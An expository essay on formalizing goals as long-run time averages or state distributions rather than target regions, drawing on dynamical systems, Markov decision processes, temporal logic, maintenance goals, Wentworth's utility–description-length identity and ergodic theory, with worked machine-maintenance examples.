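# Goals as long-run averages and state distributions instead of target states

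## Targets that are states and targets that are long-run patterns

Many goals are conditions to reach. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees, and a building crew works until a house stands on the site. Other goals are proportions over time. A factory manager may want a machine to run 90% of the time, and a grazing animal divides its hours between feeding and resting, neither of which is an end state it is trying to reach. The manager can't tell whether she has met her goal by looking at the machine once, because at any moment it is either running or stopped, and both are compatible with 90%.

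A region target is a set of states that a system tends to enter and stay in. A long-run target is a time average, or a distribution describing how much of its time the system spends in different states. Whether a long-run target describes a system better than a region target depends partly on mathematics and partly on what it takes to have a goal.

### States, attractors and basins

The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies change under a fixed rule. The state of a system is a full description of it at one moment. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and velocity, because the angle alone doesn't determine which way the pendulum will move next. The rule takes each state to the next, and applying it repeatedly from one starting state gives a trajectory.

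In *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)*, Cosma Shalizi (2025) defines the remaining terms using these. An invariant set is a set of states that the rule maps onto itself. It attracts a state if the trajectory from that state, followed for long enough, keeps getting closer to the set. If the set attracts every state sufficiently near it, it is an attractor, and its basin of attraction is all the states it attracts. The Santa Fe Institute's *Basins with Tentacles* gives the easy example of a swinging pendulum, which ends up hanging at its lowest point wherever it starts. A ball in hilly country is a slightly harder case, with one basin for each valley.

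Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this geometry to define goal-seeking without requiring a mind. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations (Flint's word for states), despite perturbations along the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while it is running, the program reaches the same answer by a different path. Another is a crew building a house inside a sealed chamber. If someone removes some of the walls at night, the crew puts them back the next day. A tree also qualifies, even though cutting off a branch changes its final shape, because its target set contains many full-grown shapes and it still reaches one of them.

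Two of the cases that Flint excludes show what the definition requires. Billiard balls rolling on a table come to rest, but moving one ball halfway through changes where they all stop, so there is no fixed target set to which they return. A capped bottle keeps its water inside, but the water ends up inside only if it starts there, so the basin is no larger than the target and the system never moves towards the target from outside it.

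A review posted beneath *The ground of optimization* pointed out that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin still tends toward the target set. Without that clause, the definition describes an attractor with a large basin, and Flint equates the target set with the attractor. His definition is therefore a pure example of a region target, and it works well for cases such as building a house or computing a square root.

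### What a set of states leaves out

Systems that never settle are harder to describe in terms of target states. Some have a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that nearby trajectories approach. In a pendulum clock, for example, if the pendulum's swing is made slightly larger or smaller, the clockwork soon brings it back to its usual arc. Flint handles limit cycles by including every state on the loop in the target set, so the system reaches the target by joining the loop and stays there by going round it. His example of a satellite in orbit is an odd choice, because he has already said in the same essay that a satellite is not an optimizing system. The clock is a better example, since a nudged satellite takes up a new orbit and shows no tendency to return to the old one.

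Describing a target as a set of states records which states the system visits but not how often. This loses nothing if a deterministic system steps through a loop of twelve states, one per tick, because it must spend a twelfth of its time in each. In continuous time, though, two systems can follow the same loop but spend more time on different parts of it. If the system is random, the set of states determines almost nothing about the share of time spent in each.

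Two machines, once in service, move between running (state A) and being stopped for repair (state B). The first spends 75% of its service time in A and the rest in B, while the second spends only 25% in A. Each machine can also be in many other states, such as half assembled, unplugged or warming up, and its crew brings it into service from all of them. Both machines therefore have the same broad basin and the same small attractor, the set {A, B}. They share a target region but differ in their long-run patterns. Shrinking the target set to A alone does not capture this difference, because both machines keep leaving A.

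Grading the states does not help on its own either. The same review objected that utility functions, which rank states from worse to better, suit agents more naturally than a sharp line between target and non-target states. That is a fair but separate complaint about Flint's definition. A ranking that puts running above being stopped applies equally to both machines, and the difference between them appears only when one averages the grades over time.

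The region view also affects what people think optimization can be. In *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, Alex Altair says that no formal definition has yet won acceptance. He lists ergodic systems, roughly those whose long-run behaviour does not divide into separate parts, among the difficult cases. He writes that optimization is in some sense impossible in them, because every trajectory eventually spreads out around the state space, and infers that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. His *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (2025) raises the same worry, saying that one cannot optimize the state if the dynamics necessarily mix up the whole state space. That seems right about the state, but it does not apply to the share of time the system spends in each state. A mechanic cannot keep the first machine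 in A for good, but can fit a better bearing so that it breaks down less often. This raises the fraction of time the machine spends in A, even though it goes on visiting both states for ever.

### A chain with two states

The simplest model for calculating such shares is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among states, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present one. We can model the first machine, once in service, as a Markov chain with one step per hour. At each step, it breaks down with probability 0.1 if it is running and is repaired with probability 0.3 if it is stopped.

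Write p for the probability that the machine is in A this hour. It can be in A next hour in two ways, by being in A now and staying (probability 0.9) or by being in B now and leaving (probability 0.3). So the probability for the next hour is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

A stationary distribution is one that this step leaves unchanged. Setting p = 0.3 + 0.6p gives 0.4p = 0.3, and hence

p = 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75.

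The numerator is the probability of leaving B, and the denominator is the sum of the two leaving probabilities. At this value, moves in either direction are equally likely. In an average hour, the machine moves from A to B with probability 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and from B to A with probability 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The average lengths of the visits give the same answer. A running spell lasts 1/0.1 = 10 hours on average and a repair lasts 1/0.3 hours, or 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the machine runs for 10 hours out of every 13 hours and 20 minutes, which is 0.75 of the time.

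The second machine reverses the first one's probabilities, leaving A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, so its share of time in A is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. A third machine that leaves A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.03 would match the first one's 75%, but each stay would last ten times as long on average. The share of time is therefore also a summary, and it omits how long each stay lasts.

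Flint's picture roughly applies here, with distributions in place of states. Suppose the first machine starts out stopped. Its probability of running is 0, then 0.30, 0.48 and 0.588 over the next three hours, and about 0.745 after ten. Each hour the distance from 0.75 shrinks to six tenths of what it was, whatever the starting point. If a saboteur stops the machine, the probabilities shift for some hours and then return. Every distribution over A and B converges to the stationary distribution, so the pattern is as robust to perturbation as a ball in a valley, even though the machine keeps switching between A and B.

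So far, 0.75 is the probability that the machine is running in a given hour. The manager may instead care about the fraction of time her one machine runs over several years. That is a time average, the limit of a quantity's average along one run as the run grows longer. An ensemble average is taken over many independent runs at the same moment, as when an inspector counts how many of a thousand such machines are running at noon. For this chain, both averages are 75% once the machines have been in service for a while. In other cases they can differ. If a supplier ships 750 machines that never stop and 250 that never start, the inspector still finds 75% running, but each machine's time average is either 100% or 0%. In other systems, the time average may not exist.

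### Adding choices and rewards

The chain above involves no choices. A system that acts is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent picks an action at each step and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Driving to work is roughly like this. The driver picks a turn at each junction, and where she comes out depends on the junction, the turn and some luck with traffic. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard components of a finite MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a distribution for the starting state, and a reward function. The reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, such as a shop's takings for the day when it opens in a given kind of weather.

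A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues allow a policy to use the whole history and to involve chance. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step and uses only the current state. For example, "take an umbrella whenever the sky is grey" is stationary, but adding "unless yesterday's umbrella stayed dry" makes it depend on history.

Occupancy is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. A week's diary that showed 56 hours asleep, 40 at work and the rest on other things would be an occupancy for one person's habits if every week were alike. In symbols, the occupancy of state s and action a is

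x(s, a) = lim (1/T) Σ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over the steps t from 0 to T − 1, and Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) is the probability of finding the agent in s and taking a at step t. The limit can fail to exist when the policy changes its rule over time, which is why *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines occupancy through every value that the running shares keep coming back to.

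The machine becomes an MDP if its operator can choose, in each running hour, between a gentle setting and a hard one. Let the gentle setting cause a breakdown with probability 0.1 and produce 10 units an hour, and let the hard one cause a breakdown with probability 0.3 and produce 14. Repairs succeed with probability 0.3 as before, and a stopped machine produces nothing. The reward is the number of units. The same formula as for the chain gives the occupancy of three policies, one of which tosses a fair coin in each running hour and so breaks down with probability 0.2:

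| Policy | Running, gentle | Running, hard | Under repair | Average units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 7.2 |
| Always hard | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.0 |

The last column multiplies each share by its reward and adds the results, which is how Colaço Carr and colleagues write the average-reward criterion. The hard setting earns the most in each hour the machine runs but falls behind over the long run. All three policies keep the machine moving between the same two states, so a region target does not distinguish them. A manager who cares only about output can state her goal using the last column, but one who has promised the maintenance crew a certain amount of work cares about the shares themselves. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026), which studies how thoroughly a policy covers the available states and actions,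 likewise focuses mainly on occupancy.

Anyone who attributes a long-run target to a system has to specify whether the target is a single average or a whole distribution, and whether it applies to one run or to many. They then have to check that the quantity is well defined and express it in a form that a designer could use or an observer could test against a finite record. Even then, it may be unclear whether the pattern should be credited to the system, because a loose shutter that bangs open and closed in the wind may also have a stationary distribution.

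## Choosing between a region, a time average and a distribution

A share of time, such as the manager's 90%, is one of several goals a person can set for a run that never ends. The table lists seven. Sₜ is the state at step t, G is a region (a set of states), and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Sums run over t from 0 to T − 1, and limits are as T → ∞.

| Target | Condition on the run | Example |
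|---|---|---|
| Reach G once | Sₜ ∈ G for some t | A crew finishes a house |
| Stay in G | Sₜ ∈ G for every t | A boiler never exceeds its pressure limit |
| Return to G for ever | For every n there is a t > n with Sₜ ∈ G | A night guard keeps coming back to the gate |
| Bound the share of time in G | lim (1/T) Σ 1[Sₜ ∈ G] ≥ c | A machine runs at least 90% of the time |
| Hold an average | lim (1/T) Σ f(Sₜ) = c | A reservoir's mean depth is 4 metres |
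| Match a distribution | lim (1/T) Σ 1[Sₜ = s] = μ(s) for every state s | An animal feeds 50%, rests 30% and walks 20% of the time |
| Keep an order of visits | After each a, no second a before a b | A pump gets an inspection between any two uses |

The definition in *The ground of optimization* combines the top two rows.

The share of time in G is the average of a quantity that is 1 inside G and 0 outside it, so bounding that share is a special case of constraining an average. Matching a distribution is more demanding than constraining a single average. A reservoir with a mean depth of 4 metres could be 4 metres deep all year, or empty for six months and 8 metres deep for the other six. Matching the distribution fixes the average of every quantity that depends on the state, but a single average generally fixes the distribution only when there are two states.

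Engineers usually specify the order in which states must be visited in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language built on words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches for a policy that maximizes a long-run average reward while satisfying an LTL formula and bounds on the share of time spent in particular states. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid of nine cells, two of them on fire. It must collect a watering can before it enters a burning cell, and it must spend at least 25% of the long run at home. It earns one unit for each step in a burning cell, and its highest possible average is 0.5 units per step.

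Under the policy the tool found for this problem, the agent fetches the can and then settles into one of two separate loops, one through the fire and one through home. The 25% holds on average over many runs, but not in any run that ends up in the fire loop. Bals and colleagues call such solutions unintuitive and added an option that restricts the search to policies with a single recurring set of states.

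### Maintenance goals

Much of the work on goals that are never completed concerns maintenance. In requirements engineering, the part of software design that settles what a system should do, Axel van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) sorts goals by the behaviour over time they require. An achieve goal requires a property to become true eventually, and a cease goal requires it to stop being true. A maintain goal requires the property to hold in every future state unless some other property holds, and an avoid goal requires it to be absent from every future state, with the same exception. Optimize goals favour behaviours that do better on a soft property, one with no clear-cut test of success. A 90% running share fits none of these types well, because it has a clear-cut test but no single state passes or fails it.

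Programmers of software agents also distinguish achievement from maintenance, but they expect lapses. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2014), in *Maintenance Commitments and Goals*, reject "always m" as the formula for maintaining a condition m, because it doesn't allow m to fail and then be restored. Their maintenance goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and it stays in force until one of them comes true. Until then, the agent monitors m, adopting a recovery goal if it believes m is false and a preventive goal if it predicts m will become false unless it acts. Once m is safe again, the agent returns to monitoring. This life cycle builds on the work of Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. A reactive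 robot refuels when the level drops below the threshold, while a proactive one acts early enough to prevent the drop.

These are still region targets, because m is true or false of the present state, but they can produce stable shares of time. A mechanic with the reactive goal "keep the machine running" repairs it after each breakdown. With the breakdown and repair rates of the earlier example, it runs 75% of the time, although nobody chose that figure. To distinguish this goal from the goal of a 75/25 split, we can ask whether the mechanic would fit a free part that raised the share to 95%. She would if her goal were to keep the machine running, but not if she wanted the split, perhaps because the repair crew has a contract for a quarter of the hours.

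Psychologists distinguish maintenance goals from other goals by what prompts the effort. *The phenomenology of maintenance goals*, a 2023 paper in *Motivation and Emotion*, separates keeping a valued state from approaching a better one and from avoiding a worse one, and reports that people feel less threat and more satisfaction with maintenance goals. In one of its studies, people listed what they had done in the past week and classed 46% of their goal-related activities as maintenance, 44% as approach and 10% as avoidance. In that sample, however, the difference in threat between maintenance and avoidance was not statistically significant.

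*Beyond Approach and Avoidance* prompted about a hundred people six times a day for two weeks. Satisfaction with the current state predicted more time spent on maintenance, and perceived threat predicted more time spent on protection. Both papers are good evidence that maintenance is a motive of its own. But in both, people maintain a valued current state, such as a secure relationship, and neither paper tests whether people treat keeping a proportion differently.

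### Snapshots, lapses and order

A region of the system's own states is the wrong form for a goal if no single state counts as success or failure. A finished house is enough to show that the crew has reached its target. If a boiler must never exceed its pressure limit, a single state can show failure but never success, because the pressure may exceed the limit later. If a machine must run 90% of the time, a single state can show neither.

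The choice also depends on whether a finite lapse matters. A single lapse permanently violates the goal "stay in G", but a finite lapse, however long, does not change a long-run time average. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective for a learning agent and proves that a long-run average reward cannot distinguish two policies whose behaviour is identical after some finite time. For example, a machine that stands idle for a century and then runs 90% of the time for ever has a time average of exactly 90%. A manager who objects to the idle century needs to add a condition on finite stretches of time.

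"Return to G for ever" allows absences of any length, provided that each one ends, so it doesn't require a positive long-run share of time in G. A guard could visit a distant gate in hours 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. He would return infinitely often, but his share of time at the gate would tend to zero. If his employer also demands that he spend 100% of the long run at his desk, only this kind of schedule satisfies both demands. Bals and colleagues note that such a policy needs unbounded memory, because the waits grow without limit. They therefore let the user set a maximum average number of steps between visits, for example 1,000. The tool then calculates how far the other demands must be relaxed.

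A state distribution does not record the order of states. A machine that strictly alternates between A and B has the same distribution as one that picks its state by tossing a fair coin every hour, since both spend half their time in each state. Counting pairs of consecutive states distinguishes them. The alternating machine produces AB and BA half the time each, while the coin-tossing machine produces AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each.

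Pairs are not always enough, though. The repeating cycle AABB also produces each of the four pairs a quarter of the time, but it never produces the triple AAA, which the coin produces one time in eight. For any k, there is a repeating cycle (a de Bruijn sequence) in which every string of k letters appears equally often, as with the coin, but half the strings of k + 1 letters never occur. A goal that depends on order therefore needs a distribution over paths, unless there is a reason to stop at a particular length. In a Markov chain, pairs are enough because the shares of the transitions determine the distribution over paths. These shares also distinguish the two 75% machines of the earlier example, one of which breaks down in 7.5% of all hours and the other in 0.75%.

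Shares and orders differ enough that, according to *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021), earlier methods for designing policies handled one or the other but not both.

### Whether the difference is only bookkeeping

Each form of target can be converted into another, but each conversion has a drawback, so the choice between them affects more than notation.

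Replacing a region target with a distribution target that puts all its mass on the region changes the goal. For example, "the house is standing" becomes "a house is standing 100% of the time in the long run". This drops the completion date, since a house finished next spring and one finished in 200 years both give a share of 100%. It also permits the guard's trick, in which the system leaves the region infinitely often but more and more rarely. And it fails for goals that only require reaching a region once, such as visiting Rome, unless one changes the model so that the traveller counts as "having visited Rome" from then on.

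Subramani and colleagues show that LTL and average reward can each express some rankings of policies that the other cannot. An LTL formula can distinguish runs by an early difference that doesn't affect their long-run average. But a formula is only true or false of a run, so in a world without chance it can't rank three policies strictly from best to worst.

Their standard requires a conversion to preserve the ranking of all policies. They chose it because a learning agent often fails to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the others matters. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses a weaker standard, under which any policy that maximizes the average reward must also maximize the probability of satisfying the original formula. It also requires that the conversion not depend on the transition probabilities, which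 the designer generally doesn't know.

Conversely, a distribution target becomes a single point if one treats whole distributions as the states. In the earlier calculation, for example, every starting distribution of the machine converged to the point 75/25. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) develops this idea for systems with choices. A policy turns the starting distribution into a sequence of distributions, and one can ask whether that sequence reaches a given set of distributions, stays in it or keeps returning to it.

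In the running example, an agent in A can stay there or move to B. From B it goes to C, and from C it either returns to A or stays in C, each with probability 1/2. The goal requires the probability of being in B to be at least 0.249 at infinitely many steps. An agent that always leaves A meets this goal because its probability of being in B tends to 0.25.

One drawback of using a distribution as the goal is computational. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (2023) remarks that even reaching and staying are surprisingly difficult in the space of distributions. Deciding either is at least as hard as the Skolem and positivity problems, two questions about linear dynamical systems whose decidability was a long-standing open problem at the time. Akshay and colleagues therefore designed their algorithm to search only for policies and proofs of a simple algebraic form. Any solution it finds is correct,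 but it can miss solutions of other forms.

Some versions are much easier. *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies whether a policy can keep the system's distribution inside a given convex set forever. If we can choose the starting distribution, this is decidable in polynomial time, roughly because averaging the distributions along any successful run gives, in the limit, a stationary distribution inside the set, and we can find such a distribution by solving linear inequalities. If a policy must exist for every starting distribution in the set, the problem is co-NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

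Stating a goal as a distribution also changes what it guarantees. A distribution describes many runs at one moment, so the supplier's mixed batch from the earlier example has a split of exactly 75/25, although no single machine in it does.

Counting what the agent does within a single run avoids this. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) adds to each state a record of how often the agent has taken each action in each state so far. The enlarged state then includes the information needed to calculate shares of time, so a goal about those shares by a fixed deadline becomes an ordinary MDP. To act optimally, the agent needs to remember only these counts, not the order of events. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same construction, with an update rule that can give later steps less weight.

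Adding counters greatly increases the number of possible states. The machine with a gentle and a hard setting has only three pairs of state and action, but after a year of hourly steps, three counters that sum to 8,760 can show about 38 million combinations. With no deadline, the counters grow without limit and the enlarged system never visits the same state twice. Dividing the counts by the elapsed time gives shares, which do settle at 75/25, but an hour's stoppage moves the share about a hundred times less after 10,000 hours than after 100. By contrast, the slope under a ball in a valley doesn't depend on how long the ball has been rolling. The counters also may not be part of the machine. They might be in the manager's logbook, and a machine that breaks down at a fixed rate behaves the same whatever the logbook contains.

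A goal for an average can also be restated as a requirement that a balance never go negative. If the machine gains one unit for each running hour and loses three for each stopped hour, its balance breaks even when it runs 75% of the time. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (2010) studies games in which a player must hold several averages at or above zero against an opponent. If the player has finite memory, this is equivalent to keeping every balance from going negative, given a large enough starting balance. But a player may need infinite memory to hold several averages, and then the equivalence doesn't apply.

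It also relies on a strategy that works whatever the opponent does, and no such strategy exists against random breakdowns. If a machine's share is exactly 75%, its balance fluctuates like a gambler's winnings in a fair game and eventually exhausts any starting credit. The time average is then exactly on target, but the balance has left its permitted region.

The sceptic is right that one can nearly always write a long-run target as a region of possible states. But these may be the states of a population of machines, or of one machine together with its full service history, and people who say that a machine has a target region usually mean neither.

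### Utilities and description length

Utilities offer another route from states to distributions. In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy objects that a set only divides states, while a utility function grades them. A house that lacks one door is outside the set of finished houses, just as a pile of timber is, but a utility function can rank it close to the top. Grades seem nearer to a distribution than a set is, and John Wentworth (2021) shows an exact relation between utilities and distributions in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*.

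The relation rests on how codes work. A good code gives short codewords to common things, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter e. Suppose that Q is a probability distribution over states of the world. The best code for Q spends −log₂ Q(x) bits on state x, so likely states are cheap to describe. If an agent's actions bring about the distribution P, the average cost is

Σ P(x) · (−log₂ Q(x)).

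Wentworth treats optimizing the world as shortening the description of its state, in a code based on the probability distribution Q. If Q gives high probability to states that contain a house, turning timber into a house shortens that description.

If u(x) = log₂ Q(x), minimizing expected bits is the same as maximizing expected utility. Conversely, for any utility function u and any positive number α, let Q(x) be proportional to 2^(αu(x)), scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Minimizing expected bits with this Q is the same as maximizing expected u. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter, pointed out that the scaling can fail when utility has no upper limit. Wentworth answered that the problem disappears if the world has finitely many states, and that otherwise it is still possible to calculate how many more bits one state needs than another.

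A region target is the case where Q is uniform over the region. Every state inside takes the same number of bits to describe, and every state outside takes infinitely many. Keeping to the region may shorten the description very little. Another commenter, localdeity, imagined a world of 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which someone dislikes a random quarter. Avoiding that quarter shortens the description only from 100 bits to about 99.58. The number of bits saved is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent cares, though the example doesn't refute the identity.

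The average cost splits into two parts:

Σ P(x) · (−log₂ Q(x)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

H(P) is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the state is. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from Q and is zero only when they are equal. Wentworth reads the divergence term as making the world look like Q. However, an agent with a Q of 75% running and 25% stopped doesn't keep a machine at 75/25, because the penalty is 0.415 bits for an hour in A and 2 bits for an hour in B.

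| Share of time in A | Entropy H(P) | Divergence D(P‖Q) | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.105 | 0.574 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |

Matching the target costs almost twice as much as never leaving A. Because each state has a fixed cost, the total is a straight line, 2 − 1.585p, where p is the share of time in A. It is lowest at p = 1, so an agent that can stay in A will stay there. The choice of α causes a related problem. Doubling every utility changes Q from 75/25 to 90/10 without changing any decision, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which distribution, if either, it is trying to keep.

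Wentworth's reading is more defensible when the agent can't change the entropy, a situation he associates with thermodynamics. The agent can then minimize only the divergence. If the entropy of the machine's state is fixed at 0.811 bits, the share in A must be either 75% or 25%. The expected description length is 0.811 bits at 75% and 1.604 bits at 25%, so the agent picks 75%. This matches the target only because the fixed entropy equals the target's. If the entropy were fixed at 0.5 bits, the choice would be between about 89% and 11%, and the agent would pick 89% whether Q was 75/25 or 60/40. In a system with two states, the fixed entropy determines the sizes of the two shares, and Q determines only which state gets the larger one.

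Wentworth also shows how to hold the entropy fixed by adding variables to the description of the world. If an agent can choose whether a coin toss or a die roll determines the outcome, we can suppose that both always happen and include both results in the state, so the entropy is the same whichever the agent chooses. Under Q, all values of the added variables are equally likely, which amounts to ignoring them. In the comments, Edouard Harris wrote out a formal version in which the quantity to be minimized rises by the same constant for every option, and Wentworth confirmed it was correct.

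Since every cost rises equally, the agent's choices don't change, and the machine still never leaves A. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, and its result is always part of the state. The agent can use the coin to choose whether the machine runs, or ignore the coin and stay in A. The entropy is 0.811 bits either way. The divergence from the enlarged Q is 1 bit if the agent follows the coin and 0.604 bits if it stays in A. Staying in A now matches Q better, but only because Q is now a joint distribution over the machine and the coin that gives heads and tails equal probability.

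The identity can express a share of time if x stands for the record of a whole run instead of the state at one moment. Q can then favour records in which the machine ran 75% of the time, and an agent that minimizes bits will aim for one of them. This repeats the counter construction and enlarges the state in the same way. It still cannot express requirements on the probabilities of different runs. For example, Subramani and colleagues consider the goal of making a certain trajectory happen with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for going higher. No way of grading complete trajectories expresses this goal, because an agent that values one trajectory above the rest will always gain by making it more likely.

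## Checking that the long-run statistics exist

A goal such as "running 75% of the time" assumes that the running share approaches a fixed value as the record grows, which doesn't always happen. Suppose a machine is idle for 1 hour, runs for 2, is idle for 4, runs for 8 and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. At the end of every running block, the machine has run for exactly two thirds of the hours so far. The idle block that follows is one hour longer than the whole record before it, so it pulls the share down to about one third. The share is 66.7% after 1,023 hours, 33.3% after 2,047 and 66.7% again after 4,095. It keeps moving between these levels over longer and longer periods, so it has no limit, and collecting more data can't help.

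This machine follows a timetable, but a fixed rule can produce the same behaviour. Bowen's eye is a flow in the plane with an eye-shaped loop that joins two saddle points at its corners. A saddle point is a resting state that attracts along one direction and repels along another. A trajectory inside the eye spirals outwards towards the loop. On each circuit it passes closer to the corners and stays near each one longer, by a roughly constant factor. Its share of time near the left corner therefore swings up and down for ever, as the machine's running share does.

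### Birkhoff's theorem

George Birkhoff proved the main guarantee against such behaviour in 1931. His theorem applies to a rule T with an invariant distribution μ, one that each step leaves unchanged, like the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Let f be any quantity that depends on the state and has a finite average under μ. Then for almost every start x, the time average

f*(x) = lim (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) as n → ∞

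exists, where Tᵏx is the state after k steps and the sum runs over k from 0 to n − 1. The average of f* over starts drawn from μ equals the average of f under μ. If μ is also ergodic, meaning that it does not split into two invariant parts, then f* takes the same value at almost every start, and that value is the average of f under μ. For shares of time, this means that almost every run spends a share μ(G) of its time in a region G.

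"Almost every" means every start outside some set that has probability zero under μ. There can still be exceptions. For example, a fair coin could produce the doubling blocks of 0s and 1s, but the probability of this is zero.

The meaning of "almost every" also depends on μ. If μ puts all its mass on one state that never changes, the theorem is true but covers only that state. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many invariant distributions, including one for each cycle of states that repeats exactly. Birkhoff's theorem applies to each distribution separately, and different distributions give different averages. Stating a long-run target for such a system therefore requires a rule for choosing among the distributions.

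The usual rule is to choose a distribution that gives the time averages for a set of starting states with positive volume (length on a line, area in a plane). Someone who sets up the system with limited precision has a real chance of starting in such a set, but practically no chance of starting in a set of zero volume. A distribution that meets this condition is called a physical measure.

### The logistic map

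The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822, 0.585 and 0.971, and the sequence never settles. It has an invariant distribution with density

ρ(x) = 1/(π√(x(1 − x))).

We can check this by asking which states lead to a given y. There are two, x and 1 − x, where 4x(1 − x) = y. Each has density 2/(π√y). Near each of them the map stretches distances by a factor of 4√(1 − y), which thins the density by the same factor. Adding the two contributions gives

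2 × [2/(π√y)] / [4√(1 − y)] = 1/(π√(y(1 − y))),

which is the density we started with. The share of time below x is F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x. A typical orbit therefore spends about 20.5% of its time in [0, 0.1] but only 6.4% in [0.45, 0.55], although the two intervals have the same length.

This distribution is ergodic, so Birkhoff's theorem gives these shares for almost every start drawn from it. The density is positive throughout the interval, so a set with probability zero also has length zero. The same shares therefore hold for all starts in the interval except a set of length zero. *The geometric approach for constructing Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen measures* (Climenhaga, Luzzatto and Pesin, 2016) uses this argument to show that an ergodic distribution with a density is always a physical measure.

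The exceptions are easy to find. An orbit that starts exactly at 3/4 stays there, because 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/4. An orbit that starts at 1/4 moves to 3/4 and stays there. One that starts at about 0.3455 alternates forever between that value and 0.9045. But these orbits are all unstable. Near 3/4, the map doubles any error at each step, so an orbit that starts at 0.7501 is far from 3/4 within about a dozen steps.

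### When the attractor has no volume

Birkhoff's theorem is not enough by itself when a system contracts volume. For example, suppose a rule moves each point (x, y) in the unit square to (2x, y/3) if x is below 1/2, and to (2x − 1, y/3 + 2/3) otherwise. One step squeezes the square into two horizontal strips that together cover two thirds of its area. After ten steps, 1,024 strips cover 1.7% of the square, and in the limit only an attractor remains, made of infinitely many horizontal lines with zero total area.

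Every invariant distribution of this system puts all its probability on those lines, so Birkhoff's theorem applies only to starting points on them. A point picked at random from the square will almost surely miss all the lines, and we can't use the theorem alone to predict what happens from there.

Two points with the same x keep the same x forever, and the vertical distance between them shrinks to a third at each step. A start off the lines therefore follows a start on them more and more closely, and any continuous quantity has the same time average for both. One of the invariant distributions is spread evenly in the x direction. It gives the right averages on the vertical segment at almost every x, and therefore from almost every starting point in the square. Lai-Sang Young's 1997 lecture *Ergodic Theory of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* explains the general case in the same way, with curved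 surfaces in place of the lines and segments.

The long-run average of a discontinuous function can differ from its average under the invariant distribution. For example, a trajectory that does not start on the lines approaches the attractor but never reaches it, so it spends 0% of its time exactly on the attractor, even though the invariant distribution gives the attractor a probability of 100%. A target region should therefore have some width, and its boundary should have zero probability under that distribution.

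### SRB measures

Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen worked out the theory for a large class of chaotic systems in the 1970s, and the distributions they found are called SRB measures. Lai-Sang Young's *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?* (2002) begins with their original setting, Axiom A attractors. At every state on such an attractor, the rule stretches distances along some directions and shrinks them along the others, at rates bounded away from zero. If the attractor does not divide into smaller ones, it has exactly one invariant distribution with any of the following properties, and that distribution has all four:

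1. It is smooth along the stretching directions, where it has a density. Across the shrinking directions it usually concentrates on a set of zero volume, as in the square.
2. Its entropy equals its average rate of stretching. Entropy here is the amount of new information per step that an observer needs to keep track of the state. For every other invariant distribution on the attractor, the entropy is lower than the stretching rate.
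3. It gives the time averages of continuous quantities for almost every start near the attractor, with "almost every" now in the sense of volume.
4. It is what remains when noise fades out. A small random disturbance at each step turns the system into a Markov chain, and the chain's stationary distributions approach the SRB measure as the disturbances shrink to zero.

The logistic map isn't an Axiom A system, because its stretching vanishes at x = 1/2, but it illustrates the second and fourth properties. Under the density ρ, the map doubles small distances on average and produces one bit of new information per step, so its entropy matches its stretching rate. The map also doubles small distances at the fixed point 3/4, but an orbit that stays there produces no information. Noise also distinguishes the two cases, because any disturbance moves the orbit off 3/4 and the doubling then carries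 it farther away.

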